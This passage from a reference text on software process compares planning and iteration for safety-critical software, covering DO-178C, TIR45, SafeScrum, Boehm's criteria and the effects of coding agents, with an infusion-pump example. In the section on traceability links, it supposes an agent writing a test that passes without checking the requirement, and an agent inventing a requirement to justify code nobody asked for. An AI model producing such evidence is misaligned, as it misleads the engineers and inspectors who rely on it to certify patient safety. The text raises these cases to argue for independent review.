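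DO-178C controls the sequence of work mainly through transition criteria, the minimum conditions for starting an activity. These criteria are mandatory at the higher levels, but the manufacturer sets them. The pump's developers could start coding bubble detection once somebody has reviewed its requirements, even if the dosing requirements don't exist yet.

A team could also build informal versions first and develop the requirements by trying them out. The forum accepts this as long as the team doesn't count its checks of informal versions towards certification. Once the requirements are mature enough, the team approves them as a baseline and then changes them only through a formal procedure. Agile teams often use "baseline" for any snapshot of their work, which can cause trouble with an inspector.

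DO-178C therefore leaves the order of work largely open but sets strict requirements for the evidence behind a release. A team may build one function at a time and finish its documents late. But the version it wants certified must have approved requirements, reviews and test results that apply to that version, trace links in both directions, and a justification for every known problem left unfixed.

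Some steps must still happen in a fixed order. The safety assessment has to come first, and the manufacturer agrees its plans with the certification authority, which may need to approve them again if they change a lot. Late changes also create a lot of extra work. If the pump's makers changed the bubble limit after the baseline, someone would have to assess the effects, and the team might have to repeat reviews and tests from earlier iterations.

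*Why DO-178C Forces Software Development To Be More Agile*, a blog post by the consultancy Advalange, acknowledges that the waterfall or V-model seems the easiest way to meet the standard's several dozen connected objectives. But DO-178C is better described as encouraging the waterfall than imposing it. *ED-12C/DO-178C vs. Agile Manifesto* reports that several Airbus projects have combined agile practices with the standard and saved money. DOD-STD-2167 also encouraged defence contractors to use the waterfall, though its text allowed incremental builds.

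### What agile adaptations settle early

In 2012 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published TIR45, a report on agile development of medical software. The current edition, *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices* (2023), draws on the experience of manufacturers that already use agile methods. According to *TIR 45 agile software development*, a summary by the consultancy Johner Institute, the report divides the work into four nested layers. A project lasts months or years and contains releases of one to several months. Each release contains increments of one to four weeks, and each increment contains stories that take a few days at most.

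The team settles high-level requirements and a coarse architecture for the whole project, and leaves detailed requirements and design to the individual stories, each of which also produces its own code and tests. The consultancy thinks this leaves too large a gap between the project and the story. Inspectors ask to see all the current requirements together, which many manufacturers find hard to provide. When the team leaves details until the last moment, developers also tend to decide them without enough input from people who study users, which leads to awkward screens and unnecessary rework.

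TIR45 lists customer feedback as a benefit of agile methods, but the consultancy notes that it does not list adapting to constantly changing customer requirements. The consultancy itself warns manufacturers against using iterations to find out what customers need. On this account, TIR45 supports building in small steps more than it supports leaving requirements open.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. In *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) checked whether a team using ordinary Scrum would meet each of the 372 clauses in the standard's software part, and had doubts about 49. They then moved hazard analysis and most of the planning out of Scrum, which left 15 clauses that would need some flexibility from the team and the assessor. Seven of these concerned documents and proof that the team had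 met the standard.

In the resulting method, SafeScrum, engineers define the system's scope, analyse its hazards and write the overall safety requirements before the first sprint. They can also settle the main architecture then. The team keeps safety requirements and functional requirements in separate lists, because the researchers had observed that safety requirements stay fairly stable while functional ones can change considerably. Cross-references between the lists let the team see, for example, that a hospital's request for faster dosing affects bubble detection.

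An early hazard analysis won't find every hazard. Stålhane and colleagues cite two practitioners who discovered most hazards as their system evolved. SafeScrum therefore repeats the software risk analysis in every iteration and checks safety as well as function at the end of each sprint. If a sprint revealed the foam problem, the safety engineers would write a new requirement and the team would add it to the safety list.

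The 2012 work was a desk assessment by three experts, who had not yet tried the method in a company. *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, by Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, later assessed 50 agile practices and reported practical experience with some of them.

*Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) describes QUMAS, an Irish firm that was already using Scrum under regulation. QUMAS sold software that life-science companies used to manage their regulatory compliance. It had replaced waterfall development with three-week sprints. Quality staff who were independent of the developers audited each sprint within three days of its end and added any failings to the backlog. Under waterfall, they had typically audited releases no more than once a year.

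When developers at QUMAS submit code, they link it to a task, and the company's tools connect that task to its requirement, design, reviews and tests. The researchers call this "living traceability". External audits went from two days to less than one, and the company thought it could deliver a customer's request in five to six weeks.

Quicker audits show that inspectors can find the evidence more easily, but the study gives no figures on defects. Two of its four authors worked at QUMAS, and the product manages documents rather than controlling a device. The study also reports no hazard analysis before the sprints, so the pump's developers would need more than this process.

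| | Settled early | Left to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIR45 | High-level requirements and a coarse architecture | Detailed requirements and design |
| SafeScrum | Scope, hazard analysis and overall safety requirements | Functional requirements and their order |
| QUMAS | The development procedure and the evidence each sprint must produce | Features and their priorities |

### Links that exist and links that are true

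Agents can now produce much of this evidence. *DO-178C*, a guide to an extension for Spec Kit, lists commands that generate tests at four levels and then tables that link those tests to requirements and designs. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that write both layers of requirements for airborne software. A manufacturer could therefore have a requirement and a linked test before any engineer has read either.

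Suppose an agent writes the test for the pump's high-level requirement. The test simulates 51 readings of air and checks that the alarm sounds, but not that the motor stops. The traceability table now links the requirement to a passing test, and the coverage analysis shows that the stop command ran. But the test would still pass if a programmer later deleted that command, so the link is not evidence that the pump stops.

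The developers could find this fault by disabling the stop command to see whether the test fails. An agent could repeat this check for every link in the table, but the check wouldn't reveal the foam problem because that mistake is in the requirement.

Documents that take little effort to write can also hide code that nobody asked for. If an agent has to explain why the restart function has no requirement, it can write one: "The software shall restart the motor after a bubble has passed." This fills the gap in the table, but nobody has decided whether a pump should restart by itself while a nurse is out of the room. Somebody responsible for safety has to make that decision, however convincing the new requirement looks.

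Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested a coding assistant at the car supplier AUMOVIO, where code comments cite requirements by number. A program looked up the full text of each requirement and gave it to the model along with the function's interface. The researchers then used automatic checkers inspired by automotive coding standards to compare generated versions of 822 functions with the versions AUMOVIO's engineers had written. These checkers look for patterns in the text of a program.

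In C, the best configuration broke 1.22 coding rules per function, against the engineers' 2.45. The researchers don't conclude that the generated code was safer. The models added checks inside every function, such as confirming that an input existed, while engineers often left out a check because another part of the program already guaranteed the result. The rule checkers analysed only the function itself, so redundant code scored better, even though it takes up memory and makes timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did best, with 0.84 violations against 1.25.

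The researchers didn't test whether the generated functions compiled or met their linked requirements. Nine developers also tried the assistant for two weeks, and only one reported that its code always followed the rules. The models were over a year old at publication, so newer ones may do better. The same caveat applies to *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), which found, according to Zinovyeva and colleagues, that none of four popular assistants produced code that followed the MISRA C++ rules by default.

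*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes checking a generated design for problems such as missed time limits and missing safety reactions before anyone deploys the code. Such a check might reveal that the pump's design never stops the motor, but not that the bubble limit is wrong.

### What a manufacturer may take on trust

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers the qualification of software tools. Qualification is meant to assure that a tool does its job as well as a person would, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*. A manufacturer must qualify a tool when it replaces part of the required work and nobody checks its output. An agent can therefore draft airborne software without qualification if engineers verify what it writes, but the manufacturer has to qualify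 an agent whose review replaces an engineer's.

This would probably be difficult. An ordinary program for listing requirements that have no tests gives the same answer every time, and engineers can try it on cases where they know the result. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its provider may replace it within months. A manufacturer might still want one, because an ordinary program can only establish that a requirement is linked to a test. Deciding whether the test checks the requirement takes some understanding of both.

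A second agent doesn't clearly count as an independent verifier either, because DO-178C's definition refers to a person other than the developer, or an equivalent tool. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists treating AI "as a tool, not a human" among the principles in its AI safety roadmap, which covers AI in aircraft and their operation. If that principle also applied to coding agents, a second agent would be one more tool to qualify. It could also share the first agent's blind spots if both use the same model family, as Zinovyeva and colleagues warn.

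Standards bodies are still working out rules for AI tools. June slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools. They also list ED-324, an aviation document due at the end of 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114, the group behind ED-324, mainly deals with aeronautical systems that use AI, so the document may not settle how to treat conventional software that an agent wrote.

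There is little evidence on agents and certified software. The AUMOVIO study used real production code but didn't follow any generated function through certification. Koch (2026), in *Agentic Agile-V*, argues that agents make traceability, independent verification and human approval more valuable. This is a proposal based on other people's studies, but it is a reasonable inference from how easily an agent can fill in a traceability table.

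### Changing the pump before and after the baseline

For now, agents can probably help most before the baseline, while the team can still freely change the requirements. Engineers could pump foam, single bubbles and rows of small bubbles through a tube, record the sensor's readings, and have an agent try ten detection rules on the recordings in an afternoon. Doctors and safety engineers could then decide how much air is acceptable in total, and the team could write that limit into the requirements.

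Suppose an independent engineer needs six hours to verify a change to bubble detection, including its requirements, tests and links. Verification takes six hours if the team tries ten rules informally and puts only the last one into the baseline, but 60 hours if each rule is verified as a formal change, even though an agent writes each rule in minutes. Fixing a problem that nurses notice only after months of use will still require another six hours of verification.

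## Criteria for choosing between planning and iterating

The pump's engineers are right to try ten detection rules before the baseline and not to try an eleventh afterwards, so they both iterate and plan within one project. Barry Boehm's general rule was to make such choices according to the risks. This idea underlies his spiral model, which he described in 1986 and published for a wider audience in 1988.

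In each cycle of the spiral model, the team works out what stakeholders need, compares ways of meeting those needs, and addresses the risks of the option it prefers. It then asks the stakeholders to approve the result and commit to another cycle. The team builds a prototype if the biggest risk is that users will reject a screen, or specifies an interface if the biggest risk is that two contractors' components might not fit together. Boehm later called the model a "process model generator" because different risks lead to different processes.

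One of those processes is the waterfall, in which a team works in sequence. Boehm thought a team should use it if the team knows the requirements, expects few changes, sees no serious unresolved risk in them, has everyone's agreement, understands the architecture, and has enough time. When all this is true, leaving the requirements unwritten is a risk. He applied the same reasoning to how much detail to specify. A team should describe the boundary between hardware and software precisely, but a precise early description of a screen layout probably does more harm than good.

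### Boehm and Turner's five criteria

In 2003 Boehm and Richard Turner proposed five criteria for judging how much planning a project needs, and drew them as a chart. Boehm (2009), in *Balancing Agility and Architecture*, gives a later version with these scales:

| Criterion | Centre of the chart (agile) | Rim of the chart (plan-driven) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticality: what a defect can cost | Comfort | Many lives |
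| Size: people on the project | 3 | 300 |
| Requirements that change each month | 30% | 0.3% |
| Personnel: share at level 1B, and at levels 2 and 3 | 0% and 35% | 40% and 15% |
| Culture: share who thrive on chaos rather than order | 90% | 10% |

The personnel levels describe how well people can apply and adapt a method. Someone at level 1B can follow its steps after training, someone at level 2 can adapt it to a familiar kind of situation, and someone at level 3 can revise it for a new kind. Agile teams need more people at the higher levels because they write down fewer rules.

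The scales run outward from a shared centre like the spokes of a wheel. A team marks its project on each spoke and joins the marks to form a shape. Agile methods suit the project if the shape stays near the centre, and the team should plan if it reaches the rim all the way round.

Many projects favour iteration on some criteria and planning on others. MSDBOK's *Balancing Agility and Discipline* adapts an example from Boehm and Turner in which about 50 people from several organisations build a supply-chain system. The requirements change quickly, which favours iteration, but the project is fairly large and a failure could cost essential funds, which favours planning. In such a case, Boehm recommends an architecture that puts the fast-changing parts in separate modules, so that the team can use agile methods there and plan the rest. User interfaces and connections to outside systems often belong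 in the agile part. If the team can't rate a risk, it should first gather more information, for instance by building a prototype.

The chart's scales are less exact than they look. The scale for changing requirements ran from 1% to 50% a month in 2003 and from 0.3% to 30% by 2009. The chart also has no rule for weighing a long distance on one spoke against a short one on another. The criteria rest mostly on experience and case studies, and nobody seems to have compared similar projects that did and didn't follow them. They are a sensible checklist, but a team shouldn't treat a position on the chart as a measurement.

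### How much architecture to settle early

Boehm's estimate of how much early architecture work is worthwhile is based on more data. *So How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a chapter in O'Reilly's *Making Software*, traces the estimate to a project of over 10 million lines of code whose managers wanted to put suppliers to work quickly. Doing so risked getting components that didn't fit together, but if the managers spent too long on architecture, the suppliers might not have time to build anything.

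Boehm added the time a project spends on architecture to the time it later loses to rework, and looked for the lowest total. Waterman, Noble and Allan (2013), in *The Effect of Complexity and Value on Architecture Planning*, and Gulati (2021), in *How much time should you spend on Software Architecture?*, read these approximate values off his charts:

| Lines of code | Best share of time for architecture |
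| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 20% |
| 10 million | 40% |

The rework figures come from COCOMO II, a model that estimates a project's cost from data on earlier projects. In *The ROI of systems engineering*, Boehm, Valerdi and Honour (2008) analysed the 161 projects in the model's data. After adjusting for other influences on cost, they found that minimal architecture work made small projects 18% more expensive than thorough work did, and very large projects 92% more expensive.

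Suppose minimal up-front work takes 5% of the schedule, thorough up-front work takes 40%, and any extra cost causes an equal delay. On the small project, minimal work adds 23% to the schedule (5% for the work itself and 18% for the delay), which is better than 40%. On the very large project, minimal work adds 97%, so thorough work is faster.

An agent changes this result if it cuts the effort of rework by a larger proportion than the effort of architecture. On the very large project, thorough architecture work takes 35 points more than minimal work and saves 92 points of rework. Thorough work is no longer worthwhile once rework takes less than about 38% of the effort it used to. Agents can probably rewrite code with far less effort than that, but rework on such a project also includes retesting everything and renegotiating with the suppliers.

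The average also obscures how much a few mistakes can cost. *The ROI of Systems Engineering* reports that 20% of defects caused 80% of the cost of rework, mostly because teams had neglected architecture and risk. One project at TRW built a network operating system and found during system testing that its architecture couldn't keep the network running if a processor failed. Another was designed for short messages but had to handle some with more than a million characters. In both cases the program's structure depended on the requirement, much as the invoice tool's records depend on whether one transfer can pay two invoices. An owner can look for requirements like these without estimating what share of the schedule to spend on planning.

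Teams on small projects can often restructure as they go. O'Reilly's *Does the Architecting Need to Be Done Up Front?*, from the same book, accepts this for projects that stay small and noncritical, but warns that a team can't wait until the sixth quarter to add security.

Waterman and colleagues concluded from 32 interviews with agile practitioners that a system's complexity affects how much teams plan more directly than its size does. Complexity grows when a system has to connect to many others, work with old software, combine several technologies or use specially written components. Ready-made frameworks reduce the planning because they come with many structural decisions already made.

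*How Much Up-Front?* (Colyer, 2015) summarises the group's later paper, which draws on 44 participants and names six forces that affect how much of the architecture teams settle early. Technical risk leads teams to settle more, while unstable requirements and pressure to deliver something valuable soon lead them to settle less. Teams also need less early design if they are experienced, trust each other and have a customer who works in an agile way.

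Some teams in that research completed the whole design before development mainly because their customers weren't agile, rather than because the technical risk was high. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how teams choose an approach than of which approach works. They covered business software, and the researchers didn't compare the projects' outcomes.

### The criteria when an agent does the building

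Criticality changes least, because a wrong dose is as dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But the scale measures only how bad the loss could be, not whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to limit it.

For delegated work, it makes more sense to measure size by the hours of judgement an increment needs and the number of people who must agree on the requirements. Boehm and Turner counted people because a large group can't keep everyone informed by talking. The Bun port was tiny on their scale, because one developer directed the agents, but by lines of code it was large enough that, on Boehm's estimate, 20% to 40% of the time should go to architecture. Neither measure shows how long people need to judge the result. Garg argues in *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it.

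The customer's skill now matters most. Agents write competent code for ordinary programs, and they know many of the standard patterns that let experienced architects plan less, but someone has to recognise when a pattern doesn't fit the problem. The bookkeeper may be at level 3 in handling payments but have no level in software, and so can judge the ledger but not whether the backups work. To check the backups too, the firm needs either a second person who knows software or a test that restores the ledger from a backup.

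The culture scale describes whether people thrive on chaos or order, so it applies to the people around an agent, not to the agent itself. Colyer reports that teams without trust and collaboration must rely on documents and formal plans. An agent in a new session is in a similar position because it has only what somebody wrote down. A firm with a relaxed, talkative culture may therefore need to write more for an agent than for a new colleague.

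A high rate of change favours iteration only if somebody can judge the increments. Suppose a tool has 40 requirements, 30% of them change each month, and each change takes 12 minutes to judge. That makes 12 changes and almost two and a half hours of work a month. If the only person who understands the requirements has one hour a month, agents will deliver seven changes a month that nobody has checked. A detailed plan won't help either, because almost a third of it will be wrong after a month. The firm should build less or give that person more time to judge changes.

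### Three further criteria

Boehm and Turner could assume that a programmer would question a strange requirement and that rework would take long enough for somebody to notice it. With agents, neither is safe to assume. The following three criteria are this reference's own synthesis of the evidence on gaming, rework and review, and nobody has tested them as a set:

- **Independent check:** can somebody tell whether the result is right by using information the agent hasn't fitted its work to?
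- **Reversibility:** can the firm undo everything the work does, including its effects on records and people?
- **Available judgement:** how many hours a week can a person who knows what is wanted spend on the work?

Each question calls for a different response when the answer is no. If no independent check exists, the firm should create one before asking for more increments. If the software's effects can't be undone, the firm should first settle the requirements that govern them, or keep the software from acting until a person approves. If nobody has time to judge the work, the firm should slow the agents down. A longer specification is a poor substitute for that time, because the same person would have to spend hours writing and correcting it.

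The eight criteria can't be combined into a single score, because a tool that sends letters to clients can look suitable for iteration on seven of them and still do harm because of the eighth. The owner should therefore apply them to parts of a job as well as to the whole, as Boehm does with lopsided shapes.

### A dashboard, an invoice tool and a pump

Suppose the firm also wants an internal dashboard that shows the owner how much clients owe. The dashboard can read the ledger but can't change it. The table compares the dashboard with the invoice-matching tool and the infusion pump's controller. The ratings are judgements about invented jobs and use the new definitions of size and skill.

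| Criterion | Dashboard | Invoice tool | Pump controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticality | Iterate: a wrong chart is mostly a nuisance | Mixed: a mistake can lose a client | Plan: a mistake can kill |
| Size | Iterate: one person judges it in minutes | Iterate: two people must agree | Plan: doctors, engineers and inspectors must agree |
| Rate of change | Iterate: the owner has new questions every week | Iterate: early use brings many requests | Mixed: fast in sensor trials, slow after the baseline |
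| Skill | Mixed: the owner may not recognise a wrong total | Iterate: the bookkeeper knows the clients | Plan: nobody knows medicine, sensors and software equally well |
| Culture | Iterate: the owner likes to try things | Iterate: the bookkeeper says what is wrong | Plan: inspectors expect documents |
| Independent check | Iterate: the bookkeeper can add up the ledger | Iterate, once a hand-matched sample exists | Mixed: trials reveal missed air, but can't set a safe limit |
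| Reversibility | Iterate: it changes no records | Mixed: the firm can rebuild the ledger but can't recall letters | Plan: nobody can undo an injury |
| Available judgement | Iterate: a few minutes a week are enough | Mixed: two hours a week cover ten reviews | Plan: specialists' hours are scarce and each formal change needs several |

For the dashboard, the owner should settle where the figures come from, who may see them, and what "overdue" means. An invoice might become overdue 30 days after the firm sends it or on a date agreed with the client, and a chart based on the wrong date would look just as convincing. The agent can guess the rest, including the layout, the colours and which charts to include, because making another version takes only minutes if the owner dislikes the result.

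Before specifying the invoice tool, the firm should find out whether it needs to build one. Boehm's table of common cases uses a small accounting system as its example of software that an organisation should acquire ready-made. Agents weaken this advice by making custom programs cheap to build, but a product that thousands of firms use probably already handles combined transfers.

If the firm does build the tool, it should first settle the requirements that the records depend on, above all that one transfer can pay several invoices and that a transfer pays only the sender's invoices. It should also keep the original bank files, and the bookkeeper should match a sample of payments by hand. The screen layout, the order of the list and the method of matching can be decided later. The waiting period before reminders can also be decided later, as long as the bookkeeper approves each reminder.

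The pump's makers should start by defining the scope, hazards and overall safety requirements, as in SafeScrum, and add an architecture that keeps bubble detection separate from the screens. They can leave the detection rule and the screens open until the baseline is set. Nurses can try the screens on a pump that isn't connected to anyone.

Boehm's closest case to the pump is a control device with several sensors. He expects only 0.3% to 1% of its requirements to change each month but still suggests a new software build every one to five days. His table also assigns Scrum, without a separate architecture phase, to a family of medical devices. That entry has the same wording as the one for simple online services, so it may be a copying mistake, and the pump's makers shouldn't rely on it.

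### Why task size isn't enough

Many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed skip the specification for small tasks. This habit has some merit because a small change usually takes less time to judge and affects less of the program. A new button colour, for example, doesn't need a page of requirements. The rule is also easy to apply, whereas few people will go through eight criteria before every request.

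But a small task can be dangerous. Raising the pump's bubble limit from 50 to 500 microlitres adds one digit to the code. The Bun port, by contrast, was enormous but needed little new specification because the team had the old code and its tests.

For a small task, the three added criteria are probably enough, and an owner can go through them in under a minute. Suppose the owner wants reminder letters to go out after one day instead of three. An agent can change this by editing one number, so under the size rule nobody would write anything down. But the firm can't recall the letters, and some payments take two days to arrive. The owner should ask the bookkeeper first and record the answer in the specification.
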